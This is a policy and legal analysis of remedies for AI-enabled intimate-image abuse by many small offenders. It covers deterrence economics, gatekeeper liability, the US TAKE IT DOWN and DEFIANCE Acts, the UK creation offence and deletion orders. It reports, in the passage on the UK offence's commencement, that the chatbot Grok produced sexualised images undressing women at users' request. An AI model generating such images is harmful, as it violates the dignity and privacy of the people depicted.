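# Remedies for AI-enabled harm committed by many small offenders

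## Why many small offenders escape ordinary liability

The law mostly deals with harm by pursuing whoever caused it. A prosecutor charges the offender or the victim sues for damages, and the prospect of either should deter others. This assumes that the offender can be identified, brought before a court and made to pay. Cheap generative AI, meaning software that produces images, sound or text on request, lets people who meet none of these conditions commit some serious kinds of harm, including fraud and image-based abuse. Image-based abuse means making, sharing or threatening to share an intimate image of a person, real or fabricated, without their consent. The typical culprit in both kinds of harm is a small offender, an individual or tiny operator with few assets who is hard to identify or reach. Most of the experience with remedies comes from image-based abuse, where legislatures and regulators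 have tried the most.

In June 2024, Molly Kelley of Minnesota discovered that a man she knew had used family photos from social media to make sexually explicit images and videos of her. He had done the same to 80 or 85 other women, most of them in the state, according to The Star's *Minnesota considers blocking ‘nudify’ apps that use AI to make explicit images* (2025). Unlike many victims, Kelley knew who was responsible, but this hardly helped her. According to The Optimist Daily's *Today’s Solutions* (2026), he kept the images on his own computer, so laws against distribution did not apply. The state's revenge-porn statute did not apply either, because nothing showed that he meant to share them. Possessing the images was not a crime because the women were all adults, and no existing law let Kelley sue him.

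### The chain behind one image

The man made an intimate deepfake, a realistic fabricated image, video or audio clip depicting an identifiable person nude or in a sexual act. He supplied the photos and the intention, and used other people's products for nearly everything else.

He used a nudify service, which is a site, app or bot that turns an ordinary photo of a person into an intimate deepfake. Earlier face-swapping software required technical skill, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the practice on the message board 4chan. A nudify service needs only a photo and a few minutes. Prices start at about $1 an image, and many services offer some images free, according to *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation.

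The service generates its pictures with an image model, often an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's control. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counted more than 200 nudify services built on openly available models. Which model a particular service uses is usually unknown. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian found that the sites advertise generative AI without naming the model, and they knew of no study that had traced which models the sites use. Anyone who wants to hold a developer responsible for a given image therefore has trouble identifying the developer in the first place.

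The service also needs a company to host it and a way to take payment. The investigative outlet Indicator examined 85 nudify sites in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* and valued the wider trade at over $36 million. Amazon and Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of the sites, and 53 let customers log in with a Google account. ISD found that many sites display the logos of familiar payment firms to reassure customers, but often route the transaction through a cryptocurrency intermediary.

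If the maker shares the picture, it spreads on a platform, which may be a large social network, a messaging service or a small site dedicated to such material. Platforms also bring customers to nudify tools. ISD traced more than 5.7 million visits to these tools back to mainstream social media. Search engines let strangers find the image by typing the victim's name, and the results can remain after the page is gone. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament in late September 2026. For ten of them, Google still returned results from a site that authorities had seized in June.

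Each company in this chain is a potential gatekeeper, a third party that can stop misconduct by withholding its service. But some offenders do not use every company in the chain. Kelley's acquaintance never posted anything, so no platform or search engine was involved in what he did with the finished images. A person who runs an open-weight model on a home computer also does not need the nudify service, its host or its payment firm.

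Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes, enacted in 44 US states by May 2026. The great majority target individuals who create, solicit or share the images, and five explicitly target companies that supply the technology.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

To see why laws aimed at individuals might achieve little, it helps to write down what a potential offender stands to lose. Let *p* be the chance that he is sanctioned, *S* the size of the sanction in money, and *W* his wealth. Nobody can collect more from him than he has, so the most he can lose is whichever of *S* and *W* is smaller, written min(*S*, *W*). If *G* is what the offence is worth to him, the threat deters him when

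*p* × min(*S*, *W*) > *G*.

In a hypothetical case, a man values making an intimate deepfake of a colleague at $60 and owns $4,000. The law sets a penalty of $100,000, but only one offender in a hundred ever pays anything. Because he cannot pay more than he owns, his expected penalty is at most $40, so the penalty alone would not deter him.

| Invented case | *p* | *S* | *W* | *p* × min(*S*, *W*) | Deterred, if *G* = $60? |
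|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | $100,000 | $4,000 | $40 | No |
| Penalty ten times higher | 1% | $1,000,000 | $4,000 | $40 | No |
| Chance of sanction doubled | 2% | $100,000 | $4,000 | $80 | Yes |
| Chance doubled, penalty cut to $4,000 | 2% | $4,000 | $4,000 | $80 | Yes |

A 1% chance of a $100,000 penalty is an expected penalty of $1,000, which should be enough to deter the man if he could pay the full amount. He has only $4,000, so his expected loss is $40, and the penalty does not deter him. Multiplying the penalty by ten would not change his decision, and cutting it to $4,000 would not weaken the threat, but doubling the chance of a sanction would change his decision.

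Cheap tools lower *p* even if the police work as hard as before. Suppose, again with invented figures, that prosecutors can handle 100 cases a year and that 10,000 people commit the offence. The chance of prosecution, *p*, is then 1%. If an easy-to-use app doubles the number of offenders, *p* halves, and the expected loss for the man in the example falls to $20. Laws designed for a handful of firms avoid this problem because an agency can watch every firm at once.

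Victims must also weigh the cost of suing against what they could collect. Identifying the person behind an anonymous account can require court orders against a platform and then an internet provider, and suing a defendant abroad adds the cost of a foreign court. If all this costs $15,000 and the defendant owns $4,000, a claimant who is certain to win still ends up $11,000 poorer. Some laws provide statutory damages, a fixed sum that a claimant can recover without proving the amount of loss, which makes the case easier to prove but does not increase what the defendant can pay.

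The formula is crude because it assumes a rational, risk-neutral offender and leaves out shame, job loss and prison. Prison matters most here, since a sentence does not depend on the offender's wealth. Criminal law is therefore not limited by *W*, but its deterrent effect still depends on *p*.

### Judgment-proof offenders and vanishing ones

Lawyers call a person judgment-proof if they have too little money, or are too far out of reach, for anyone to collect a damages award or fine from them. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how this affects behaviour. In his example, an injurer with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that brings liability of $100,000 exactly like one that brings liability of $30,000, because he cannot lose more than he has.

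Shavell described the consequence for whether people take up a risky activity at all. Let *b* be the benefit of the activity to the injurer, *x* the cost of the care he takes, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident given that care, and *ℓ* the loss if one happens. Society gains from the activity only if *b* > *x* + *p*(*x*)*ℓ*. A risk-neutral injurer whose assets *y* are less than *ℓ* goes ahead whenever *b* > *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. The two thresholds differ by *p*(*x*)(*ℓ* − *y*), the expected harm that victims bear and the injurer does not take into account.

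Shavell was writing about accidents, so his results on how much care people take have little bearing on someone who deliberately makes an intimate deepfake. He also found that people who cannot pay for all the harm they may cause take up risky activities too often, and this result carries over directly. His point about insurance does too. Someone with $30,000 in assets who buys $100,000 of liability cover spends 70% of the premium on losses he would never have paid himself, so he may sensibly buy none. Victims of small offenders can therefore rarely expect an insurer to pay, especially since the law may refuse to enforce insurance for deliberate wrongdoing.

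People often confuse the problem of offenders who have no money with the problem of offenders who are impossible to find. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* proposes keeping the term "judgment proof" for those who cannot pay (a low *W* in the formula) and "disappearing defendant" for those whom nobody catches (a low *p*). Teenagers are often easy to find but unable to pay. At a high school in Iowa, someone used AI to make nude images of 44 girls from photos they had posted online, and four male classmates now face juvenile charges, according to *The Deepfake Dilemma* (2025), published by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. A nudify operator hiding behind an offshore company has plenty of revenue but no known address. A court order that reveals names would help against the operator, but it would not make the teenagers able to pay.

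### Certainty matters more than severity

*Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) reviews research on how the threat of punishment affects behaviour and ranks the certainty of punishment as most important, followed by its speed and then its severity. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* likewise advises policymakers that the certainty of being caught is a far more powerful deterrent than the punishment itself.

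Internet copyright is a rough historical comparison. In 1997 Congress made it a crime to wilfully share copyrighted works over networks, even without seeking profit. Without more money or priority for enforcement, the change did not return copying to its pre-network level, according to Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*. The law exposed more people to prosecution, but the odds of being prosecuted stayed about the same.

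Tyler's review also gives reasons to doubt that a small rise in *p* would do much. People respond to the risk they perceive, which can differ a good deal from the real one. One study he cites found that a publicised crackdown on drunk driving reduced offences only until drivers realised that their chance of being caught was still low. The effect of perceived risk is also usually weak. In research on drug laws, differences in perceived risk explained about 5% of the variation in drug use. Another scholar cited in the review suggests that a risk below roughly 30% has little or no influence. If anything like that threshold holds here, the invented example of a man who gives up when his risk rises from 1% to 2% is too optimistic, and no realistic number of prosecutions would deter most makers.

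Deterrence also depends on motive. In Tyler's summary, it works for crimes committed for money, such as burglary, but fails for crimes that express a feeling or arise in the heat of the moment. Someone who makes an intimate deepfake of a former partner out of spite is probably committing the second kind. Deterrence should work better on the people who sell the tool, because they are in business, but only if they can be found.

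### Moving responsibility along the chain

Shavell ended his article with a list of possible answers to the judgment-proof problem, some of which fit small offenders badly. For example, the state could require liability insurance or a minimum level of assets before anyone takes up an activity, as many US states require insurance of car owners. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, later warned that such rules may wrongly exclude people with few assets. They also require someone to check a person's finances before the activity begins, and nobody does that when a person opens a website. A nudify company or a model developer is easier to license than its customers.

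Other items on the 1986 list are more promising: criminal penalties, direct regulation, publicly financed funds for victims, and liability for third parties who have some relationship with the injurer. In Shavell's account, third-party liability reduces risk to the extent that the third party has its own assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A payment firm has the assets, but it is harder to say whether it has that control.

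*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) gives the classic economic answer to the question of which third party should bear the cost. In cases such as accidents and pollution, the cost should fall on the party that can avoid it most cheaply, which lawyers call the cheapest cost avoider. If nobody knows who that is, the cost should fall on whoever can most easily bargain with that party.

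The cheapest-avoider test places liability on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. In principle that is the small offender, who can avoid the harm for nothing by leaving the photo alone. But the law cannot make him bear the cost, so the practical question is who can prevent the harm most cheaply among those the law can reach. This is the reasoning behind an upstream duty, a legal duty on someone earlier in the chain than the offender. A nudify service would have to give up its business to avoid the harm, but society would lose very little because the business consists of the harm. Precautions by the developer of a general image model could also affect millions of harmless pictures.

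Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who neither commit misconduct nor chiefly profit from it but might be able to prevent it. He had accountants and lawyers in mind, and their clients' frauds. Zittrain, who carried the idea over to the internet, quotes Kraakman's four conditions:

1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties cannot deter it.
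2. Gatekeepers lack sufficient private reasons to stop it themselves.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Image-based abuse easily meets the requirement that the misconduct be serious and undeterred. Private incentives to curb it are patchy. Ding and colleagues note that Apple and Google removed dozens of nudify apps from their stores, but only after press coverage.

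Most gatekeeping proposals have trouble with reliability because of displacement, the return of blocked activity under another name, owner, place or tool. If a payment firm drops a nudify site, the site may switch to cryptocurrency. When one model-sharing site banned models depicting real people in 2025, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another site. Gatekeeping still has some value, since the operator loses time and customers with every move. But the number of closures is a very poor measure of how much abuse remains.

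Offenses are much harder to detect at some points in the chain than at others. Kraakman distinguished "bouncers", who turn away people who are bad in some simple and visible way, from "chaperones", who monitor a client closely over time. A host can act as a bouncer towards a site that advertises undressing, because the home page shows what the site offers. A platform that has to decide whether the woman in a nude photo agreed to its publication needs the kind of knowledge a chaperone gains through close monitoring, which it doesn't have.

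*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists the familiar weaknesses of gatekeepers: they may care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongdoing, they depend financially on the clients they are meant to police, and several gatekeepers on one transaction affect each other's behaviour. The last weakness is relevant to a chain with a host, a login provider, a payment firm and an app store, where each can reasonably blame the others.

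### Four jobs for a remedy

Remedies for image-based abuse can serve four purposes, and achieving one does not guarantee the others. A remedy can stop the harm by getting an image taken down and keeping it down. It can compensate the victim, which requires finding someone who can pay. It can deter other people. Or it can prevent the image from being created.

A notice-and-removal rule, which requires a platform to delete material within a set time after a valid request, would not have helped Kelley because no platform held the images. A right to sue would have offered her compensation, but no more than the man owned. Prosecution might have deterred a few others, but she would have received no money unless the court ordered restitution. Preventing the images would have required someone to act against the nudify service before he uploaded the photos. When an image is already circulating at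 a school, however, removal within hours helps the victim more than a judgment two years later.

### What remedies cost everyone else

Kraakman also considered the burdens that gatekeeping places on innocent third parties. Online, the greatest is the loss of lawful speech. The deterrence formula explains this loss, because a large platform, unlike a small offender, can pay its fines and so responds to penalties. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a post is worth $1 to a platform and that leaving up one illegal image costs it $10,000. The platform does best to delete any post with more than a one in 10,000 chance of being illegal. Nearly all the posts it deletes near that threshold will be lawful, such as art, sex education, a performer's own work, and perhaps a news report about the abuse itself. *Shielding the Messengers* (2012), from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT),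 a US digital-rights group, makes the general point that the threat of liability leaves intermediaries less willing to host what users write.

Carlos Cortés, of the Center for Freedom of Expression at Palermo University in Buenos Aires, argues that much of the online conduct governments want to control fails Kraakman's test. His main example is piracy, where the rules also restrict lawful creation and education while the pirates move elsewhere. He adds that large companies can afford to comply but start-ups may not be able to. His objection is strong against duties on general-purpose platforms but much weaker against duties to refuse service to nudify sites, which have hardly any lawful use.

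A badly drawn duty can also discourage the vigilance it is meant to produce. In 1991 a US court rejected a defamation claim against the online service CompuServe because it saw the company as a passive distributor. Four years later a New York court treated its rival Prodigy as a publisher, partly because Prodigy screened what its users posted. Zittrain notes that the Prodigy court acknowledged the company might respond by becoming more passive. Congress overrode the ruling in 1996.

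The other large drawback is the loss of privacy, because a platform can find forbidden images in private messages only by inspecting the messages. Hashes, which are short codes computed from images, reduce the problem by letting platforms recognise copies without holding the images. But they work only for images that somebody has already reported, and a nudify service can produce a new one in minutes. Proposals to raise *p* by identifying users also threaten privacy. Requiring a verified name on every account would make it easier to catch a man who posts an intimate deepfake, but it would also make it easier to find a woman hiding from a violent former partner.

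## Prosecuting the people who make and share the images

Prison works even on an offender with no money, but only if the law covers what he did. Minnesota had no offence that covered Molly Kelley's acquaintance, who made the images but didn't share them. The US Congress has since made it a crime to publish an intimate deepfake, while the British Parliament went further and made it a crime in England and Wales to create one, even if nobody else ever sees it.

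### The American publication offence

The TAKE IT DOWN Act became federal law on 19 May 2025. Its criminal provisions took effect that day, and a separate duty on platforms to remove images took effect a year later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the Act makes it a crime to use an online service to "knowingly publish" an intimate image of an identifiable person. The image can be real or a "digital forgery", meaning one created or altered with AI or other technical means. A distinctive birthmark can be enough to identify a victim whose face is not visible.

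If the person in a forged image is an adult, prosecutors must prove all of the following beyond reasonable doubt:

1. The defendant knowingly published the image.
2. He meant to cause harm, or the image did cause harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational.
3. The person depicted did not consent to publication.
4. She had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
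5. What the image shows is not a matter of public concern.

For a real image, the third element is instead that the defendant knew, or should have known, that the person reasonably expected the image to stay private. If the person is under 18, consent and public concern don't matter, but the defendant must have meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child or to arouse someone's sexual desire. The Act exempts good-faith disclosures to the police and publication for legitimate medical, scientific or educational purposes. It also makes it a crime to threaten to publish an image in order to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause distress.

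| Maximum prison term | Real image | Digital forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing, adult victim | 2 years | 2 years |
| Publishing, victim under 18 | 3 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish, adult victim | 2 years | 18 months |
| Threatening to publish, victim under 18 | 3 years | 30 months |

Kelley's acquaintance would still have committed no offence under this Act, because he published nothing. A man who sends a fake nude of a colleague to one friend might not be covered either. The Act does not define "publish", and the Congressional Research Service notes that a court could read the word as making something known to the public, which would exclude an email or direct message to one person. One federal court has read publishing to include direct messages on Twitter, but it was interpreting a different section of the same communications statute. If a court finds the word ambiguous,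 it may apply the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The definition matters because much image-based abuse is shared through private messages.

### The first convictions and charges

The first person convicted under the Act, as far as prosecutors know, is James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio. *Fake Images and Real Victims*, by the journalist Beck, follows the case from its start. A woman who had ended a relationship went to the police in Hilliard, Ohio, after almost two weeks of threatening messages from unknown numbers. Strahler had been sending them while consoling her as a friend. Some of the sexual images sent with the messages were real, and others were fabricated with AI, including videos that showed her with her own father.

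The police questioned Strahler two days after she came forward, and he admitted it. They arrested him on a municipal charge and served him with an order not to contact her. Three months later, in April 2025, one of her co-workers began receiving the images. The police warned Strahler again, but the messages continued. When investigators examined his phone, they found that he was targeting two other women he had dated.

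The local forces passed the case to the FBI, and Strahler was arrested on federal charges in June 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026 to cyberstalking, producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. He had harassed at least six women and used the faces of boys from his community to make sexual videos. A judge later sentenced him to 15 years, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*.

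The new offence can account for very little of that sentence, because publishing forgeries of an adult carries two years at most. The Act was also only weeks old when Strahler's campaign ended, and it could not apply to anything he had posted before it became law. He would probably have gone to prison without it. The image counts include an unknown number of files that were not intimate deepfakes. The more than 700 images he posted showed "real victims and animated persons", and investigators flagged another 2,400 files on his phone as showing nudity, altered child abuse material or violence.

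When the victims are children, prosecutors already have much stronger laws. Another Hilliard man received 14 years in prison for two child pornography crimes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison*. He had used AI to make abuse images from pictures of real children he had access to, but he had also distributed images of real abuse. The case began with tipline reports about his activity on a messaging app. The new Act excludes material that already violates specified child exploitation laws, so it mainly affects images of adults.

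In May 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged two more men, whose cases better show what the publication offence can do alone. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* alleges that a 51-year-old from New Jersey published at least 360 albums depicting about 90 women after the Act took effect. A 20-year-old from Texas allegedly published about 113 albums depicting about 50 women, some of them private individuals. Beck reports that one album started from graduation pictures in a high school yearbook. Neither man had been convicted. Each faces up to two years in prison on the charge, however many victims it covers.

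Beck thinks the Act gives prosecutors a useful tool against prolific or persistent offenders, but that its value against the isolated ex-boyfriend or classmate is unclear. The first three federal cases support this. The defendants allegedly targeted well over 100 women between them, and two drew large audiences on adult sites. As of July 2026, federal prosecutors had taken 14 months to reach those three. State prosecutors also bring cases, so three is not the national total, but a federal caseload of this size can hardly change the odds of prosecution for someone who makes a single image.

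### The British creation offence

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* created the British offence, which took effect on 6 February 2026. It covers anyone who intentionally creates a "purported intimate image" of another adult without that person's consent and without reasonably believing that they consent. The image must look like a photograph or film. Prosecutors do not have to prove harm, a wish to cause harm or any plan to share, so what Kelley's acquaintance did in Minnesota would be an offence in England today.

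A companion offence covers asking someone to make such an image. The person who asks is guilty even if nobody makes it, and even if the person asked lives abroad. Accepting an offer can count as a request, so the offence should cover a customer who commissions a picture from a stranger on a message board. The justice minister Davies-Jones (2026) explained in a letter to Parliament, *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images*, that sharing an intimate image, or threatening to share one, was already a crime.

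The maximum sentence is six months in prison, a fine or both, and only magistrates' courts, the lower criminal courts, hear these cases. These courts must normally receive a case within six months of the offence, which would have ruled out many victims who learn about an image late. For the creation and request offences, Parliament extended this limit to three years, as long as the charge comes within six months of the prosecutor having enough evidence. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving a "reasonable excuse". The Act does not define the term, and ministers must review how the defence works within two years.

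Parliament created the offence in 2025, but it did not take effect until ministers issued regulations in January 2026. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, explained the delay to the House of Lords by saying that the criminal justice system needed time to prepare, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2026). The regulations followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which had been undressing women in photos at users' request. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced three million sexualised images in about eleven days, according to IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn* (2026).

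The offence covers only some "sexualised" images, and the users were spread around the world. But if even one in a thousand of those images met the British definition, a single product would have generated 3,000 illegal images in eleven days. For each one, police would need to identify the maker, establish that the victim had not consented and find an officer with time to investigate.

### Deletion orders

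A conviction does not by itself remove an image. British courts can already treat the image made in a creation offence, and anything that contains it, as property used to commit a crime, so they can take away a phone or laptop. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds image deletion orders, which can also cover copies stored elsewhere. These orders require a convicted offender to destroy or delete an image, or remove it from an internet service, by a set date. They can extend to other intimate images of the same victim, and are available after convictions for creating, requesting, taking or sharing intimate images. A court that decides against an order must give reasons.

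Disobeying a deletion order carries up to five years in prison, ten times the maximum for creating the image. This gives the victim some leverage over an offender who has served a short sentence or paid a fine and still has a copy. But the order covers only images in his possession or control, and it doesn't bind strangers who have downloaded the picture. It also requires him to do only what is "reasonably practicable", and the police may struggle to prove that he kept a copy on a device they never found.

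Ministers must also bring the orders into force, and had not done so by July 2026. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces, warns that only some of the Act took effect on 29 June. Courts will be able to use the orders only for offences committed after the orders start, so victims of the Grok episode will not benefit. The Act also makes it a crime to supply nudify tools, but that offence does not cover the customers.

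### Where cases drop out

Strahler's victim got further than most because she knew about the images, the police found the sender in two days and he confessed. Cases can fail at each of these points and at several later ones. A victim who never learns of an image cannot report it. This problem particularly affects the creation offence, because the makers it newly covers are those who don't share their images.

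Police may tell a victim who does report that no law applies. A British woman known as Jodie found fabricated sexual images of herself on a website with her personal details. Her closest friend was responsible, but police told Jodie that no crime had been committed, according to IBTimes UK. New offences remove this obstacle for later victims, though officers still have to know the offences exist. A lawyer who works on such cases told Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) that people often assume the fakes are as easy to spot as old Photoshop edits, when they look real.

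Careless offenders can be easy to identify. The FBI matched the New Jersey defendant's profile picture on an adult site to his driving-licence records, Beck reports. An offender with a blank profile and a disposable account leaves much less evidence. Even when investigators have a suspect, they need his device. Kolina Koltai of Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, told Michigan Public that it is extremely hard to learn which tool someone used without access to his devices or browser history. DWF advises officers to secure devices, screenshots, account details and metadata early, because people can alter or delete this material very quickly. A force that seizes a phone but does not examine it could miss both the proof and other victims. Strahler's phone revealed women the police had not known about.

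Some cases also end with a response too mild to stop the offender. Strahler sent more images after a local arrest, a protection order and a police warning. Refuge, a British charity that supports women facing domestic abuse, calls conviction rates for all intimate image offences "woefully low" and wants mandatory training for police and prosecutors. Its referrals for technology-related abuse rose by 62% in 2025. That figure covers people seeking help from one charity for every kind of such abuse, so it does not show a rise in deepfakes. It suggests that demand on the police is growing while few cases end in conviction.

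A low conviction rate may mean that police are dropping good cases, which training would help with, or that more victims are reporting cases with no identifiable suspect, which training would do little about. To tell these causes apart, police forces would have to publish how many reports led to an identified suspect, to an examined device and to a charge, and how often the victim withdrew.

### Offenders who are children

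Many offenders are schoolchildren. In most of the deepfake cases handled by Matthew Faranda-Diedrich, the lawyer who spoke to Michigan Public, both the victims and the offenders were aged 14 to 16. Within two years, he went from never having seen such a case to having five or six at a time. One lawyer's cases may not be representative of all offenders, but the Iowa high school case follows the same pattern.

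The new laws fit these children awkwardly. Under the American Act, publishing a fake nude of an adult carries up to two years in prison, and publishing one of a child carries up to three. A 15-year-old who posts a fake nude to humiliate a classmate therefore commits the more serious offence, although a juvenile court would treat him differently from an adult. Britain's six-month creation offence covers only images that appear to show adults. A boy there who makes a fake nude of a girl in his class instead falls under the older law against indecent images of children, which Parliament wrote with adult abusers in mind and which carries much longer sentences.

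This mismatch is one argument for dealing with most pupils through school discipline, education or diversion, in which a young offender completes a programme instead of facing prosecution. Another is that, according to deterrence research, the certainty and speed of punishment matter more than its severity. A school can often identify the culprit and act within days, while Strahler's case took well over a year to reach a sentence. Some pupils may also think of the picture as a joke, and a lesson beforehand could stop them from making or sharing it. Faranda-Diedrich himself wants schools to teach children about the harm.

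He also wants schools to call the police at once. He considers these images child pornography and says no administrator who learned of child sexual abuse material would hesitate to report it. Practical reasons also support calling the police. A headteacher cannot get a warrant for a phone or compel an app to hand over its records, and a boy who deletes the pictures may already have sent them to others. A school may be tempted to treat a serious case as a prank to protect its reputation. And the victim may have to share a classroom with the boy who did it.

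Calling the police does not commit anyone to pressing charges. Officers can secure the evidence and find out how far the images have spread. Prosecutors can then choose diversion for a boy who made one picture and regrets it, or charges for one who targeted dozens of girls or carried on after a warning. This seems better than having the school decide alone, before anyone has looked at the phone. Police forces would need to have officers available for what may be a large number of small cases.

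### Whether prosecution reduces offending

Prosecution can stop a particular offender. Only custody stopped Strahler, and his imprisonment protects his victims from him for years. A conviction also establishes publicly that the victim suffered a crime, something Jodie spent years fighting for. Prosecution offers victims little compensation, since the main penalties are prison and fines, and fines go to the state.

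The Act's effect on everyone else is much harder to establish. The two men charged in New York allegedly posted more than 470 albums after Congress had made publication a crime. If the allegations are true, the new offence failed to deter them. But criminal cases include only the people the law failed to deter, not those who read about the Act and decided not to alter a photo.

Police statistics would not settle the matter either, because a new offence usually raises the number of recorded crimes. Officers record reports they once turned away, and more victims think the conduct worth reporting. A better test would compare places that increased prosecutions with places that did not, using anonymous surveys of what people have made or shared, or visits to nudify sites. It would need several years of data, and the British offence of creating the images took effect only in February 2026. The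 first American sentence came later still.

For now the case for deterrence rests on general research, which suggests that punishment deters poorly when the chance of detection is low. Publicity could raise the perceived risk for a while, as it once did with drunk driving. The effect should be strongest on men who post hundreds of albums under a lasting account name, because they leave a trail that prosecutors have shown they will follow. Someone who makes one image at home and keeps it faces almost no risk, even in England, where making it is now a crime.

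## Lawsuits and statutory damages

A victim can still sue if the police drop her case. She doesn't need a prosecutor's agreement and has to show only that her account is more likely than not to be true. Any money awarded goes to her instead of the state. But someone has to pay for the lawsuit first, and the person she sues may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay.

### What a fixed sum changes

In an ordinary damages claim, the claimant has to prove what she lost. The harm from an intimate image is mostly distress and fear. She may also have lost a job, but the employer will give another reason for it. To prove her loss, she may have to hand over medical records and answer the other side's questions about how anxious she was before. Statutory damages spare her this because the law sets the sum in advance.

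A fixed sum can also attract a lawyer. American lawyers often work for a share of the winnings, commonly a third. Suppose a case takes $15,000 of a lawyer's time and is certain to succeed. If the victim can recover only a proven loss of $10,000, the lawyer earns about $3,300 and will turn down the case. If the law fixes the award at $150,000, the lawyer earns $50,000 and the case is worth taking.

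Statutory damages work only if the defendant can pay. If he owns $4,000, a lawyer working for a third of the recovery can collect only about $1,300, however large the award. Some statutes also make the loser pay the winner's legal fees, but a defendant who can't pay the award can't pay the fees either. Statutory damages help most against a former husband with a house and a salary, and very little against a teenager. State laws often make parents liable for a child's deliberate wrongdoing, but usually cap the amount at a small fraction of $150,000.

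### The federal action of 2022

In March 2022, Congress gave people a federal right to sue anyone who discloses an intimate image of them without their consent, if the defendant knew they had not consented or recklessly ignored the possibility. *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, the section of the U.S. Code that contains this right, took effect that October. Plaintiffs can claim either their actual losses or $150,000, plus legal fees. The judge can order the defendant to stop showing the image and can let the plaintiff sue under a pseudonym.

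The law is broader than the TAKE IT DOWN Act because "disclosing" an image includes transferring it, so a private message to one friend clearly counts. Agreeing to pose for a picture or sending it to a partner does not count as consent for others to share it. The exceptions cover good-faith reports to the police, legal proceedings, medical uses, matters of public concern, and commercial pornography, unless someone used force, fraud or coercion to make the pornography.

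The federal law on disclosing intimate images may not cover deepfakes. It defines an intimate image by the exposed body parts "of an identifiable individual", or by that individual's sexual conduct. A deepfake puts the victim's face on a body generated by software, so a defendant can argue that the image doesn't show her body or her conduct. The law also covers only disclosure, so it would not have helped Molly Kelley.

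In a 2025 case in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, a woman alleged that the defendant had obtained a private video she had sent to a romantic partner and shown it to others through Facebook. She gave up any claim for actual losses and asked instead for the fixed sum of $150,000, along with a court order and her legal fees.

Nobody appears to have published a count of suits under the 2022 law or a total of what claimants have collected. Court records would not easily supply that total, because a judgment records what the defendant owes, not what he pays. We therefore cannot tell whether the $150,000 has compensated many victims or hardly any.

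### The DEFIANCE and NO FAKES bills

The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, which the US Senate passed on 13 January 2026, would amend the 2022 law to cover intimate deepfakes. A fake would count if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real picture, even if it carried a label admitting that it was fake. The person depicted could sue anyone who knowingly did any of the following without her consent:

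- made the fake, or possessed it, intending to disclose it;
- disclosed it;
- asked for it and received it;
- made it without any plan to share it, if he knew or recklessly ignored that making it had harmed her or was reasonably likely to.

In every case, the defendant must also have known that she did not consent or recklessly ignored that possibility. The third item would cover a man who commissions a picture on a message board, and the last would cover conduct like that of Kelley's acquaintance.

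The claimant could recover $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She could instead claim her actual losses, including any profit the defendant made. To prove profit, she would only have to show his gross revenue, and he would have to prove his expenses. The judge could add punitive damages and order him to delete the images. She would have ten years to sue from the day she reasonably discovers the violation or turns 18, whichever is later. That would help victims who learn of an image long after someone made it.

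If 85 women each won $150,000 from one man with ordinary savings, he would owe $12.75 million, and the women would compete for the same few thousand dollars.

The bill has no clause on platforms. Supporters such as the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, count this as a strength, because a law aimed at people who make or share deepfakes gives platforms no new reason to delete lawful posts. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a tracker of politicians' positions, also records Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2024 objection that an earlier version could bring a flood of lawsuits against platforms that were trying in good faith to remove deepfakes. That seems unlikely for ordinary hosting, since the bill would leave in place the 1996 law that shields platforms from most claims over what their users post. That protection is less certain for a company whose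 own chatbot produces the image.

The House had not voted on the bill by 2 December 2026, according to Semblen. Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, went to the Capitol on 17 November to push for a vote (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*, 2026). Semblen lists no member of Congress as opposed, but it found clear positions for only eight. If the House does not act before this Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to start again (Fight for the Future, *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*).

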